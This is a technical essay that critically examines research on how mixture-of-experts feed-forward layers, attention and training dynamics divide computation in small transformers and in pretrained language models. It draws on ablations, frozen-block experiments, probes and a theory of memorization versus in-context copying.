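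Smithline and Mascioli use a narrow dense FFN to split the 32-point accuracy difference between the dense and MoE networks into two parts. Narrowing the dense FFN raises accuracy from 11.9% to 23.7%, and splitting the inputs among four experts of that width raises it to 44.3%. By this accounting, about a third of the difference comes from the reduced width per token and two thirds from the partition.

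The calculation is correct, but one could also do the steps in the other order, partitioning the block first and then narrowing the experts. The GLU runs include the intermediate design, a partitioned block at full width, but the plain MoE runs do not.

| | One block | Four experts |
|---|---|---|
| Full width per token | 11.9% (GLU 9.7%) | GLU 18.3% |
| Quarter width per token | 23.7% | 44.3% (GLU 41.7%) |

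In the GLU networks, partitioning at full width adds 9 points and then narrowing the partitioned block adds 23, so width accounts for nearly three quarters of the shift when the changes are made in this order. The two families of networks score within 3 points of each other in both designs they share, so most of the disagreement probably comes from the order of the changes and not from the GLU. Each change seems to matter much more when the other is also made. When two causes reinforce each other like this, no split into shares is correct, and "one third capacity, two thirds partitioning" describes the result of only one order.

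Nobody ran a plain MoE with four experts of 256 units or a single GLU of 42 units, so each half of the table is missing one cell. With both runs, one could check the interaction within a single family.

The split between narrowing and partitioning also depends on the measure. The largest attention head accounts for 29% of the attention contribution in the dense network, 57% with the narrow FFN and 63% with either kind of router. By that measure, narrowing explains about four fifths of the change and partitioning very little. The results also vary between seeds. With a standard deviation of 12.5 points over five runs, the MoE mean of 44.3% is uncertain by about 15 points either way, which makes the 21 points attributed to partitioning similarly uncertain.

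### From the ablation gap to a cause

A hard capacity limit can't explain the extra 21 points. If all four experts have identical weights, the MoE block computes the same function as a single 64-unit FFN, whichever expert the router picks. The MoE can therefore represent everything the narrow FFN can, and more, yet the MoE network relies more on attention. More directly, the MoE networks also solve the task when attention stays frozen, so a sparse FFN can learn everything the task requires.

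This excludes the strongest capacity explanation and leaves a weaker one. With fewer hidden units per token, good settings of the FFN's weights may be rarer or require more precise values, so training would more often end at a solution in which attention does part of the computation. This explanation does not require the two blocks to race. It predicts that the shift should fade gradually as the width per token grows. In MoE-GLU networks with experts of 42, 64 and 170 units, accuracy without the FFN did fall gradually, from 41.7% to 32.5% to 18.3%. The racing explanation makes the same prediction, however, because a wider block may also learn faster.

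Smithline and Mascioli compare the shift to the effects of dropout, a training method that switches off random units at each step. But they ablated the networks only after training, and they measured neither the gradients that reached the two blocks nor how fast each block learned the addition. Their data fit both their conjecture about gradient descent and the weaker capacity account. An experiment that changed a block's learning speed while keeping its size would test the conjecture, but the paper doesn't include one.

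It isn't clear that the racing explanation predicts the result for these networks. Each expert processes about a quarter of the tokens, so its weights receive gradients about a quarter as large as those in a block that processes every token. Saxe and colleagues found that a path active on only a fraction of the data learns more slowly for this reason. In the worked model, under plain gradient descent, a path that starts at 0.01 and receives a quarter of the gradient ends up with only 3% of the output. Under idealized Adam, however, the size of the gradient doesn't matter, so the two paths would end up equal.

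The networks were trained with AdamW, which largely corrects for small gradients, so something else would have to make the experts learn more slowly than attention. Noise could do this, because an expert's gradients come from fewer examples and vary more from step to step. Adam's denominator includes that variation, so noisier gradients still slow learning. The router may also send digits that need the same operation to several experts. Each expert would then have to learn the operation separately, whereas attention's weights learn from all the digits together. This duplication would fit the random-router result, but it is speculation until someone measures the learning speeds.

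The ablation is also hard to interpret, because setting the FFN's output to zero puts the network in a state that never occurred in training. A low score can mean that the remaining block lacks the information or that its output is missing a correction the FFN normally supplies. Suppose that attention identifies every digit correctly but always adds 2 extra points to the score of the digit 0, and the FFN has learned to subtract them. Without the FFN, the network may answer 0 for almost every input, although attention identified the digit correctly. Replacing the FFN's output with its average over all inputs would keep the correction and give a very different accuracy.

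There is a hint of this in the dense networks, which get 11.9% of the digits right without their FFN, less than half of what they would get by continuing to write 0 in the fourth place. Either the FFN alone was supplying that 0 or its removal upset the balance between the scores, and the accuracy doesn't show which. Smithline and Mascioli are aware of the general problem and use attribution, patching and frozen training alongside the ablations. The attribution moves in the same direction, which is some evidence that the shift is real, but the size of the shift, and therefore the division into 12 and 21 points, depends entirely on the zeroed networks.

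Accuracy also exaggerates small differences. If attention alone gives the correct digit a score of 3.0 and the highest-scoring wrong digit 2.9, the ablated network is right. If the two scores are swapped, it is wrong, although attention's contribution has barely changed. A modest increase in that contribution could therefore raise accuracy without the FFN by many points. The shift in attribution from 40% to 60% is probably a better measure of how much computation moved to attention than the near-quadrupling of accuracy.

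### Pretrained mixture-of-experts language models

The shift is largest on this task. It is only about 6 points on modular addition and close to zero on a counting task, so Smithline and Mascioli do not claim that the same percentages apply to large language models. They cite two studies that compare large MoE models with dense ones. Both studies score a neuron by adding its output to the residual stream and measuring how much the log-probability of the correct answer rises, a method related to direct logit attribution.

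*Decoding Knowledge Attribution in Mixture-of-Experts* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) summed these gains separately for the FFNs and the attention layers of three MoE and three dense models, on prompts that ask for a fact, such as the capital of Canada. If sparse FFNs pushed work into attention, attention's share of the total gain should be higher in the MoE models. That share is 31% in both the dense Mistral-7B and its MoE relative, Mixtral-8x7B. It is 39% in the dense Qwen 1.5-7B and 30% in Qwen 1.5-MoE, the opposite of the predicted difference. OLMoE, an MoE model, has the highest share at 47%, but the dense Llama-7B has 44%, and the study includes no dense model from OLMoE's family.

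These figures are evidence against the claim that sparsity always moves work into attention, but they have little bearing on the claim about narrow experts. Each of Mixtral's eight experts is as wide as Mistral's whole FFN, and each token uses two of them. A Mixtral token has more hidden units available than a Mistral token, so Mixtral lacks the bottleneck in the addition networks. Qwen 1.5-MoE runs four routed experts per token, plus shared experts that process every token, so it divides tokens among experts less strictly. The wide-expert control on the addition task suggests that any shift into attention in such models should be small.

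Li and colleagues also varied the number of active experts in Mixtral, and the setting with no experts comes close to the ablation on the addition networks. The correct answer was among the model's ten most likely tokens on 90% of prompts with two experts per token, on 86% with one, and on none with no experts. Attention alone evidently cannot recall these facts in Mixtral, but the test removes the FFN from every layer at once, and there is no matching test on a dense model. A dense Mistral without FFNs would presumably score zero too, so the result can't show whether Mixtral relies on attention more than Mistral does.

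*Deconstructing Pre-training* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares OLMoE-1B-7B, an MoE model with 64 experts per layer, with the dense OLMo-7B throughout training. Both models come from the same laboratory, which released checkpoints from many stages of training. In the dense model, the average importance of attention declines steadily while that of the FFNs rises irregularly to 0.270 after 600,000 steps. In the MoE model, the average importance of attention starts at 0.319 and settles near 0.290, while that of the FFNs levels off at about 0.3 within the first 100,000 steps.

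This is the closest large-scale parallel to the small-network result. As the dense model's FFNs improve, its attention matters less, while attention in the sparse model keeps its role. Wang and colleagues suggest that the dense model's heads become increasingly redundant as its FFNs consolidate. But the importance levels are averages per layer, and OLMoE has 16 layers to OLMo's 32, so only the trends are comparable. The models also differ in training data (OLMoE's contained more code and mathematics), training length and the number of weights active per token (about 1.3 billion in OLMoE and 7 billion in OLMo). Any of these differences could affect how quickly attention's importance declines.

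The head ablations from the same study conflict with the small-network result. Masking the ten most important attention heads lowered accuracy on factual prompts by 9.4% in OLMoE and 50.4% in OLMo, even though ten heads are a larger share of OLMoE's 256 heads than of OLMo's 1,024. Masking only the most important head lowered it by 0.06% and 16.5%, respectively. If OLMoE had moved work into attention as the addition networks did, with one head taking most of it, its top heads should matter more than OLMo's, but they matter far less. Wang and colleagues conclude that sparsity spreads knowledge over more components. However, a masked head may matter little because other heads do the same job, so the small drop after masking ten heads is compatible with attention as a whole doing more in OLMoE.

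OLMoE isn't short of hidden units either. For each token it runs 8 experts of 1,024 units, a total of 8,192 units for a stream vector of 2,048 numbers, or four to one. The dense OLMo has 11,008 units for a vector of 4,096, or 2.7 to one. In the addition networks, the ratio is four to one for the dense FFN and one to one for the MoE. OLMoE has the partition into experts but not the bottleneck in hidden units, so it is a poor test of a result that depends heavily on both.

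No study so far has repeated the frozen-router control in a large model and then measured the division of work. Two recent studies test how random routing affects the quality of a language model's predictions, and their results conflict. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) trained models of 76 to 84 million weights and found that assigning tokens to experts by a fixed random rule, or by a hash of the token, made perplexity only 1.1 to 2.2 points worse, from about 34. (Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, and lower is better.) Each of these simple routers had one run. *Self-Routing* (2026) found that random routing did substantially worse than a trained router in a model the size of GPT-2. The two studies used different designs, and neither removed the FFN to see what attention could do alone. If training the router matters for quality in some large models,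 it may also matter for the division of work there, whatever the result for three-digit sums.

In a deep MoE model, attention heads also influence which experts run in later layers, a complication that can arise only partly in a one-layer network. Li and colleagues suppressed a single head in Qwen 1.5-MoE and found that the router's average probability for its top four experts fell by 54%, while the model's score on factual prompts fell by 29%. Forcing one particular expert to run brought back 85% of the original score. Masking a head in such a model therefore removes the head's own contribution and also changes which experts run downstream, so part of the damage comes from the change in FFN computation.

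Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Cross-Layer Contributions to Mixture-of-Experts Routing in LLMs*, split the router's scores in four MoE language models into the amounts that each earlier block had added. Except in the first few layers, the outputs of earlier MoE blocks usually influenced the choice of experts more than attention's outputs did. A one-layer addition network has no earlier experts, so its router receives only the token's own vector and attention's output.

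## Training with attention or the feed-forward network frozen

Sparsity shifted computation into attention in the addition networks, but that alone doesn't show that the sparse FFN couldn't do it. Smithline and Mascioli tested this by training their designs again with one block frozen at its random starting weights while the rest learned. They froze attention in some runs and the FFN in others, on three tasks, with five seeds for each combination.

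### Three tasks with one block frozen

One task, *add-7*, is adding 7 to a three-digit number. In *modular addition*, the network reads two numbers from 0 to 112 and outputs the remainder when their sum is divided by 113, so 100 and 20 give 7. It trains on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and is tested on the rest. In *histogram counting*, the network reads ten symbols from an alphabet of 32 and outputs, at each position, how many times that position's symbol occurs in the sequence. For the shorter sequence A, B, D, D, B, B, the correct output is 1, 3, 2, 2, 3, 3. The networks for modular addition and counting are larger than those for add-7, with 512 hidden units in the dense FFN and 128 in each of the four experts.

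| Task | FFN design | Accuracy with attention frozen | Accuracy with the FFN frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add-7 | Dense | 100% | 100% |
| Add-7 | MoE | 100% | 100% |
| Modular addition | Dense | 100% | 3.9% |
| Modular addition | MoE | 99.8% | 1.6% |
| Counting | Dense | 98.3% | 96.6% |
| Counting | MoE | 99.3% | 96.0% |

On add-7, the sparse FFN learns every sum with attention frozen at its random initialization, so a hard limit on the FFN's capacity cannot explain the shift. Attention can also learn the task with the FFN frozen the same way. Joint training could have reached either solution or any mixture of the two, and it reached different mixtures for the dense and sparse designs.

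The results include final accuracies but not learning speed, so they cannot distinguish the weaker capacity explanation from the training-dynamics explanation. If the sparse FFN learns more slowly than the dense one, it should need more steps to reach 100% with attention frozen, just as the half-speed path in the worked model takes about twice as long to finish alone. Comparing the two designs' learning curves would test this with little compute, since Smithline and Mascioli ran all their experiments on one laptop.

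### Modular addition, where the FFN has to learn

Attention can stay random in modular addition because the task requires little of it beyond averaging the two inputs. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) describes an algorithm that works this way, which *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) attributes to small transformers with constant attention weights. The embedding, which turns each input symbol into a vector, places the numbers on a circle like the hours on a clock face. Attention averages the two points, which gives a point in the direction halfway between them. On a 12-hour clock, 2 and 4 average to a point in the direction of 3, and 1 and 9 to a point in the direction of 11. The FFN then doubles the angle. Doubling 3 gives 6, and doubling 11 gives 22, which is 10 on the clock.

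Equal attention weights are enough for the averaging. If the two numbers are nearly opposite each other on a circle, their average falls close to the center and its direction is hard to read, so networks use several circles with different spacings. Doubling an angle takes a nonlinear function, which the FFN provides. Smithline and Mascioli conclude that attention alone cannot compute what modular addition requires. This would explain why sparsity shifts so little computation on this task, where the FFN supplies 88% to 99% of the correct answer's score after ordinary training.

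But the 3.9% score may reflect unfinished training rather than a hard limit. In the same paper, the ordinary dense network, with nothing frozen, averaged only 66.8% on the test pairs. Networks often memorize the training pairs long before they get new pairs right, a delay known as grokking, and some runs were still only memorizing after 40,000 epochs. In a larger set of 20 runs, only 12 got past this stage. All the dense runs with attention frozen reached 100%, so freezing a block can make success more likely.

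The GLU results support the same conclusion. With the FFN frozen, these networks averaged 58.5% with a standard deviation of 46.4 points, which suggests that about three runs solved the task and two didn't. All five had the same architecture and differed only in their random weights.

*Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (Zhong and Andreas, 2024) froze both attention and the FFN in two-layer transformers. Only the embeddings and the output matrix were trained, which for modular addition came to less than 1% of the weights. With a stream of 1,024 numbers, these networks reached 100% on addition modulo 199. With a stream of 16 numbers they got 1.3%, while a fully trained network of that width got 97.2%. A wide enough random FFN therefore doesn't prevent a network from learning modular addition. Smithline and Mascioli's networks had one layer and a stream of 128 numbers, and they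 trained on 30% of the pairs instead of 95%. Any of these differences could account for their failures, so I read the 3.9% as a sign of either reduced capacity at that size or unfinished training.

### Counting, which either block can learn

Either block can learn to count while the other stays random, with 94% to 99% accuracy across all four designs. But when Smithline and Mascioli trained both blocks together and then set the FFN's output to zero, accuracy fell to 11.5% in the dense networks and 12.0% in the MoE networks, close to the 10% expected from guessing. Removing attention instead left 19.2% and 17.0%, respectively. These results are compatible because the frozen runs show solutions that training could have found, while the ablations test the one it found when both blocks were trained.

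Behrens, Biggio and Zdeborová (2024), in *Counting in Small Transformers*, worked out two ways for a one-layer transformer to count that place the computation in different blocks. In *inventory-based counting*, attention only averages. Suppose the input is A, B, D, D, B, B, attention gives each position a weight of 1/6, and the symbols' vectors are perpendicular and of length 1. The FFN has one hidden unit per symbol, which takes the amount of that symbol's vector in the residual stream and subtracts 1. At a position holding B, the stream contains one full copy of B's vector from the input and 3/6 of a copy from attention, so the B unit computes 1.5 − 1 = 0.5, which is the count divided by 6. The units for A and D come out negative, and the nonlinear function sets them to zero. The same attention weights work for every input, but the FFN needs a unit for every symbol in the alphabet.

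In *relation-based counting*, attention compares the symbols, and the FFN needs only one hidden unit. Suppose the sequence begins with an extra start token, and a head gives equal weight to the start token and to every symbol that matches the current one. The weights add up to 1, so the start token gets 1/4 at a position holding B, 1/3 at D and 1/2 at A, and the FFN can read the count from that weight. Without a start token, the weights on the matching symbols add up to 1 however many there are. In the experiments of Behrens and colleagues, networks with ordinary attention and no start token came close to 100% accuracy only when both the stream and the FFN had at least as many units as there were symbols.

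The capacity explanation therefore predicts that, with an alphabet of 32, an FFN much narrower than 32 units cannot do inventory-based counting, so attention has to make the comparisons. This prediction doesn't apply to Smithline and Mascioli's networks, where each expert has 128 units, or four per symbol. Behrens and colleagues leave open which method training favors when a network has room for both, and some of their trained networks looked like mixtures of the two.

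### A shift that the ablation misses

Smithline and Mascioli found a shift in the counting networks by training linear probes, which are simple classifiers, on the finished networks' internal vectors to see whether the count could be read from them. They probed the stream before attention, after attention and after the FFN.

Attention raised the probe's accuracy by 0.572 in the dense networks and by 0.722 in the MoE networks. The gap of 0.15 is larger than the standard deviation between seeds in either design (0.083 and 0.036). After attention, the probe predicted the correct count at 75.5% of positions in the dense networks and 90.3% in the MoE networks. Attention therefore did more of the counting in the MoE networks, although the ablation results differ by only half a point.

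With the FFN's output set to zero, the output matrix receives the residual stream as it is after attention, which is also what the probe was given. The probe recovered the count from these vectors 90.3% of the time, but the output matrix got 12.0% right, because it had learned to read the stream only after the FFN's output was added.

Without the FFN, the networks' answers depend little on the true count. If they were independent of it, the accuracies on ones, twos, threes and so on could add up to no more than 100%. (A network that always answers 5 scores 100% on the fives and 0% on everything else.) For the counts from 1 to 9, the accuracies without the FFN add up to 117% in the dense networks, 124% in the MoE networks and 101% in both GLU designs. The ablated networks mostly give a middling answer such as 4 or 5 whatever the true count, even though the stream contains information about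 it.

Smithline and Mascioli treat attention and the feed-forward network as having complementary roles in counting, so that attention cannot replace the feed-forward network. This is true of the trained network if its output matrix is left unchanged, but a near-chance score after ablation is poor evidence that no computation moved between the two blocks.

The probes show that the count is available after attention, but not that the FFN uses it. The FFN's own gain fell from 0.244 to 0.092, but this is not independent confirmation, because final accuracy is close to 100% in both designs and any increase in attention's gain must therefore reduce the FFN's. One other measurement points the opposite way, since half of the hidden units in the MoE networks responded strongly to particular symbols, as inventory-based counting requires, compared with a third in the dense networks.

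The GLU networks are the best evidence against a hard limit. Attention raised the probe's accuracy by only 0.101 in the GLU networks and 0.178 in the MoE-GLU networks, and more than 90% of their hidden units were selective for particular symbols, so they apparently kept an inventory in the FFN. They too could count with either block frozen. Networks with nearly the same number of weights, all able to solve the task both ways, therefore divided the work very differently depending on the form of the FFN's nonlinear function. A strict capacity limit can't explain that difference, although nobody has shown that learning speed does.

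### What a frozen block still contributes

Smithline and Mascioli write that the "FFN alone reaches 100% on add-7" in the MoE networks, but frozen attention still moves digits between positions, and the FFN learns to interpret the blend it receives. Without attention, the FFN could not do add-7 because it would never receive the carry. A frozen FFN also helps, because each hidden unit computes a fixed random nonlinear function of the stream that the trained parts can learn to use. Testing whether attention can do add-7 without this help would require training a network with no FFN from the start.

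In *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025) measured how much a random block can contribute by comparing a fully trained transformer with three restricted versions. The first has frozen random query and key matrices but trains everything else. The second replaces the attention weights with a random mixing pattern that is the same for every input, and the third has a frozen FFN. In the retrieval task, the network reads up to 30 pairs of symbols and has to return the partner of a given symbol. Chained retrieval repeats this lookup, using each answer as the next query. Dashes mark combinations that their comparison leaves out.

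| Task | Fully trained | Random queries and keys | Fixed random mixing | FFN frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 100% | 97.0% | 11.2% | 100% |
| Chained retrieval | 99.99% | 96.7% | 48.6% | 99.9% |
| Ten-digit addition | 98.6% | 100% | 100% | – |
| Modular addition | 100% | 100% | 100% | – |
| Memorizing random pairs | 100% | 69% | 67% | 19% |
| Wikipedia text, log perplexity (lower is better) | 2.78 | 3.07 | 3.73 | – |

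Networks can still learn both kinds of addition with fixed random mixing, which fits the 100% scores for add-7 and modular addition with attention frozen. They can learn retrieval with random queries and keys but not with fixed mixing, because a random query matrix still multiplies a stream vector that training can shape. The network can learn embeddings that, after passing through the random matrices, produce large attention weights at the right positions, and Dong and colleagues found working induction heads in such networks. They also proved that one layer with frozen random queries and keys, plus an FFN, can approximate any continuous function of bounded inputs in which each output depends only on the current and earlier positions. Fixed mixing can't do this because its output is a linear function of the stream. The frozen attention weights in Smithline and Mascioli's runs also depend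 on the input, so that attention can do far more than mix positions in fixed proportions.

Freezing part of a network reduces how much it can memorize. The task was to store 262,144 random associations of 9 bits each, about 2.36 million bits in total. Freezing the FFN left 394,880 of the 790,400 weights trainable, so the network would have had to store about 6 bits per trainable weight to learn everything, and it stored only 1.13. The fully trained network needed 2.98. A failure after freezing can therefore reflect the lost capacity rather than a limit of the block that still learns. A success is much easier to interpret, because the network did the task with fewer trainable weights.

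Zhong and Andreas found the same contrast in their random transformers, which reached 100% on addition and retrieval but memorized only 4.5% of the random associations, against 80.5% for a fully trained network of the same width. They argue that training the embeddings steers the network's activity into a few directions in which the random weights already compute something suitable. To test this, they trained random transformers with a stream of 512 numbers to imitate smaller networks. The imitation worked for networks with streams of up to about 12 numbers and got sharply worse at 16 and 32, which suggests that a transformer with frozen internal weights can learn only tasks that need few directions.

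A frozen network can also fail because of how its random weights were scaled. Dong and colleagues trained the same kind of random transformer on ten-digit addition. It reached 100% accuracy with two layers but 23.5% with eight, because the vectors of different tokens become more alike as they pass through random layers. They chose the starting weights of their fixed-mixing network to prevent this, and with a trained FFN it still reached 100% with 16 layers.

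Donier (2019), in *Capacity allocation analysis of neural networks*, offered a general reason why freezing often does no harm. He conjectured that if a set of parameters is redundant, fixing them at random before training doesn't affect the best model that the others can reach. For example, suppose a linear model depends only on the product of two weights, and the best product is 12. If one weight is frozen at 2, the other can learn to be 6, and the product can't reach 12 only if the frozen weight is exactly 0. The conjecture is about linear models, and it requires the frozen parameters to be redundant as a group. For add-7, attention and the FFN may each be redundant when the other is trained, but not both at once. The conjecture also concerns only the best reachable model, so it doesn't predict how joint training divides computation between components.

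Freezing attention can also be harmless because attention would have learned little anyway. *Towards Understanding Self-Pretraining for Sequence Classification* (2026) froze all attention weights in transformers that learned classification tasks from scratch. Performance stayed about the same on every task except PathFinder, a visual task, and even improved on the image dataset CIFAR-10. Freezing the FFNs as well usually lowered performance. The study's interpretation is that attention learns little from the labels even when it is free to train. If so, freezing attention moves no work to the FFN, because attention was not doing that work before.

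Some tasks also require both parts to learn. *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs* (2026) proves this for a small transformer with one attention head that learns to recognize a family of formal languages. The network cannot learn the whole family if only the attention layer or only the output layer trains. It can learn the whole family if the output layer trains for one step, then attention trains for one step, and then the output layer trains to the end. The order matters because attention gets a useful gradient only after the output layer has learned something.

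*A Controlled Study of Attention-Only Transformers* (2026) went beyond freezing and trained language models without any FFNs. At equal depth, their loss on held-out text was 0.47 higher than that of models with FFNs, so they gave the correct next token a probability about 37% lower on (geometric) average. With equal training computation, the gap was still 0.26. The study also found that content is stored elsewhere in the network when there are no FFNs. The capacity explanation holds trivially here, since a missing block cannot store anything.

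## Memorizing labels or reading them from the context

Accuracies after freezing show which solutions a network can reach, but not how fast each block reaches them. Nguyen and Reddy measured that speed on a task that an FFN can solve by storing every answer and attention can solve by copying the answer from the input. They wanted to explain why transformers tend to memorize training data when its variety is small but learn to use the context when its variety is large, with a sharp switch in between. The capacity explanation is that the network runs out of room to memorize.

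### One task, two solutions

Nguyen and Reddy generate K items, each a random vector of 63 numbers, and label each one +1 or −1 by coin flip. A training sequence contains N = 100 labeled items drawn at random from the K, followed by one of those 100 items without its label, which the network must predict. The answer is always in the context, so attention can find the matching item and copy its label (in-context learning). But the K items never change, so the FFN can also store all their labels and ignore the context (in-weights learning).

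Two tests after training distinguish copying from memorization. The first uses new items with their labels in the context, which the network can solve only by copying, and the second uses items from training with no copy in the context, so the network has to rely on memory.

The network has one attention layer followed by a three-layer FFN with 512 hidden units. Nguyen and Reddy trained it with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which is gradient descent on small random batches. When K was well below 10,000, the networks memorized the labels and failed on new items. When K was well above 10,000, they copied and failed on old items whose labels were missing from the context. Near 10,000, the solution depended on the random seed. In networks that learned to copy, accuracy on new items stayed at chance for a long time and then jumped to 100%.

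A rough count makes a hard limit at 10,000 labels doubtful. Ten thousand random binary labels contain 10,000 bits, and an FFN with three weight matrices of these sizes has nearly 300,000 weights. The transformer that Dong and colleagues trained to memorize random associations stored almost 3 bits per weight. But training may fail to use that capacity, so the count can't establish whether the FFN would learn all the labels.

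### A model with two added scores

Nguyen and Reddy's minimal model keeps the FFN but reduces attention to two trained numbers. The FFN computes one score from the unlabeled item alone, and attention computes another from the context. The network adds the two scores and predicts the label +1 if the total is positive.

The first attention number, β, sets how strongly attention favors an item identical to the unlabeled one. If all other items are perpendicular to it, the matching item gets a weight of e^β/(e^β + N − 1). With N = 100, that is 1% at β = 0, 60% at β = 5 and 99.6% at β = 10. The second number, w, multiplies the weighted average of the labels that attention retrieves. Copying requires both numbers to be large, and both start near zero. For this early stage, Nguyen and Reddy derive

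dw/dt = (c₁/N)(e^β − c₂w)

dβ/dt = (c₁/N)·w·e^β

Here t is training time, which is proportional to the number of steps, and N is the number of labeled examples in the context. c₁ is the probability that the FFN alone gives to the wrong label, averaged over the K items. It starts at 1/2, when the FFN is guessing, and reaches 0 if the FFN memorizes every label perfectly. c₂ is 1 minus the ratio of the average squared wrong-label probability to c₁. It rises from 1/2 towards 1, and its only effect is to slow the growth of w.

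The first equation makes w grow even while attention is spread evenly, because e^β is 1 when β is 0. This happens because the average of the context labels is slightly useful even without any matching. If 55 of the 100 labels are +1, the unlabeled item, which is one of the hundred, has a 55% chance of being +1. Once w is positive, attending to the right item improves the prediction, so the second equation makes β grow. A larger β then makes both w and β grow faster through e^β.

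In a numerical solution of the equations with N = 100, c₁ and c₂ fixed at 1/2, and both numbers starting at 0, the change is abrupt. The matching item gets about 1.9% of the attention after 200 units of time, about 4% after 250, and nearly all of it by about 275.

### How memorization slows copying

In the minimal model, the FFN and attention share no weights, so memorization can affect attention only through c₁ and c₂. The loss creates this link. With a negative log loss, raising the correct label's score by a small amount lowers the loss by that amount times the probability still on the wrong label. Improving attention's score therefore lowers the loss less when the FFN already gives the right answer, and the gradient reaching w and β shrinks in proportion.

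For example, suppose the FFN gives the correct label a score of 3 for every item. The probability of the wrong label then falls from 0.5 to 0.047, so attention learns less than a tenth as fast as it did at the start. If the FFN drives this probability to zero before attention starts learning quickly, w and β stop changing, and the network never learns to copy.

At this stage, the FFN affects attention's learning far more than attention affects the FFN's. Attention's effect on the loss is divided by N and is tiny until copying begins, so the FFN memorizes as though attention were absent. In the worked model of two interchangeable paths, both paths reduced the shared error from the start. Here attention contributes almost nothing for a long time and then nearly everything, so the outcome depends on whether the FFN finishes memorizing first.

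Since c₁ multiplies the whole right-hand side of both equations, halving it makes the same development take about twice as long. Nguyen and Reddy use this to define a clock for attention,

I_K(t) = 2 ∫₀ᵗ c₁(t′) dt′

The factor of 2 makes the clock run at normal speed while the FFN's predictions are still at chance, and the clock slows as the FFN memorizes. Copying appears when the clock reaches about N√(2π)·e^(−β₀), where β₀ is the starting value of β. For N = 100 and β₀ = 0 this gives 251, slightly less than the 275 above because the formula ignores the c₂ term.

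### A criterion for limited capacity

I_K(∞), the value the clock would reach if training never ended, is the total learning signal that memorization leaves for attention. Copying appears only if this total exceeds the amount attention needs.

If I_K(∞) is infinite, Nguyen and Reddy call the network capacity-constrained. The FFN always leaves enough error for attention to keep learning, so copying always appears eventually. If I_K(∞) is finite, the FFN can memorize the data, and the outcome depends on whether it does so before attention learns to copy.

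To find out which case applied, they trained the FFN on its own to memorize K labels and recorded c₁ throughout. For K from 500 to 50,000, c₁ fell fast enough for its total to be finite. By this criterion, the FFN had enough capacity at both the threshold of 10,000 and at 50,000. The total grew roughly as K^0.7, so doubling K multiplied it by about 1.62. Near a hard capacity limit, the total would be expected to rise more and more steeply and then become infinite, but the steady power-law growth shows no sign of this.

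The evidence is weaker at the top of this range because Nguyen and Reddy verified near-perfect memorization only for K up to 10,000. For larger K, the finite total depends on how c₁ would have continued to fall after the measurements ended.

The criterion also doesn't match a hard capacity limit exactly, because data with many rare items can meet it without any shortage of room, and a shallow path may too. Suppose the memorizing path in the earlier worked model has L equal weights in a row and trains on the negative log loss. Its score s grows at a rate of L·s^(2−2/L) times the error. The total error left for other paths is the integral of 1/(L·s^(2−2/L)) as s grows without bound, which is infinite for one or two layers and finite for three or more.

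A two-layer path could thus count as capacity-constrained even though it can fit the answer perfectly. In practice, the extra signal would arrive too slowly to matter, because raising the score from 10 to 100 would take around e^100 units of time. The FFN in Nguyen and Reddy's experiments has three layers, so its finite total agrees with the toy calculation, but a real FFN storing thousands of labels is much more complicated.

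### Predictions for the full transformer

The threshold K* is the K at which the total signal equals the amount attention needs. That amount is proportional to N, and the total signal grows as K^0.7, so K* should grow as N^(1/0.7), or about N^1.43. Doubling the context doubles the time attention needs, and the FFN takes twice as long to memorize only if it has about 2.7 times as many labels to store. A threshold of 10,000 items at N = 100 would therefore rise to about 27,000 at N = 200.

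Nguyen and Reddy tested this by training the original transformer, not the minimal model, at many values of N and K. They measured an exponent of 1.41.

This is their best evidence against a hard limit, because the number of labels an FFN can store doesn't depend on how many examples the context contains. If capacity set the threshold, it should have stayed at the same K. The predicted exponent also came from FFNs trained separately, so it wasn't adjusted to fit the transformer. The near-perfect agreement is partly luck, though, because the exponent of 0.7 is approximate, and using 0.65 or 0.75 instead would have changed the prediction to 1.54 or 1.33.

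The theory also explains why networks trained from different seeds give different results near the threshold. The total signal attention needs to start copying depends exponentially on the random starting value β₀. Suppose the FFN leaves a total signal of 260 and c₁ decays exponentially. With β₀ = 0.3, attention needs 186 and starts to copy at time 325. With β₀ = 0, it needs 251 and starts at 865. With β₀ = −0.3, it needs 338, more than the FFN leaves, so it never copies. Most networks should therefore learn to copy fairly early or never.

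Nguyen and Reddy found this pattern when they trained about 250 seeds with K = 9,666. Few seeds learned to copy late in the roughly 450,000 training steps. A hard capacity limit does not explain why identical networks would split in this way.

Two more tests measured how long attention takes to learn copying. To prevent memorization, they drew new items at every step, and they trained about 100 seeds for each context length. The median time to learn copying grew in proportion to N, as the formula predicts, though a minority of seeds took much longer. The proportionality also held in a two-layer transformer.

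The other test used contexts that each contained exactly 50 labels of each kind. This removes the small hint that starts w growing, and the term e^β in the first equation becomes e^β − 1, which is 0 at the start. Depending on the starting weights, w can then become negative and lead the network to a poor solution. With about 20 seeds for each K, the threshold rose greatly and many runs never learned to copy. The labels were as hard to store as before, so the FFN's capacity cannot explain the change.

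In these tests, Nguyen and Reddy varied the data and the random seeds but never changed the learning rate of one path on its own. Their case relies on a theory that made correct predictions, which is less direct evidence than slowing one path and seeing the threshold move.

### Why copying fades

*The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, a 2023 paper, reported that the ability to copy labels from the context can disappear if training continues for long enough. Memorization gradually replaced copying while the training loss kept falling. This is puzzling because the context always contained the answer, so copying already solved the task.

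In Nguyen and Reddy's model, copying fades because of weight decay. Once attention copies reliably, it removes most of the error, and now the FFN is the path with little left to learn from. Its learning signal shrinks by a factor of e^(−w), which is less than 1% at w = 5. It keeps memorizing anyway, very slowly. The loss at this stage is approximately

c₃·e^(−w) + λw²/2

where λ is the strength of weight decay on w, and c₃ is the average of e^(−s) over the items, with s the FFN's score for the correct label. At the start c₃ is about 1, and it falls as the FFN memorizes. The value of w that minimizes this loss satisfies w·e^w = c₃/λ. With λ = 0.001, w is 5.25 when c₃ is 1, but only 1.75 when c₃ has fallen to 0.01 and 0.57 when it has fallen to 0.001. The penalty on w stays the same while the benefit of copying disappears, so attention's contribution drains away.

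Without weight decay on w, w would keep growing and copying would never fade. In the one-layer transformer, copying faded when Nguyen and Reddy regularized the attention weights more heavily than the FFN weights. Stronger decay on attention made copying fade sooner, and very strong decay prevented it from appearing.

The fading is more evidence against a hard capacity limit, because a network that first copies labels from the context and later memorizes them had the capacity to memorize them from the start.

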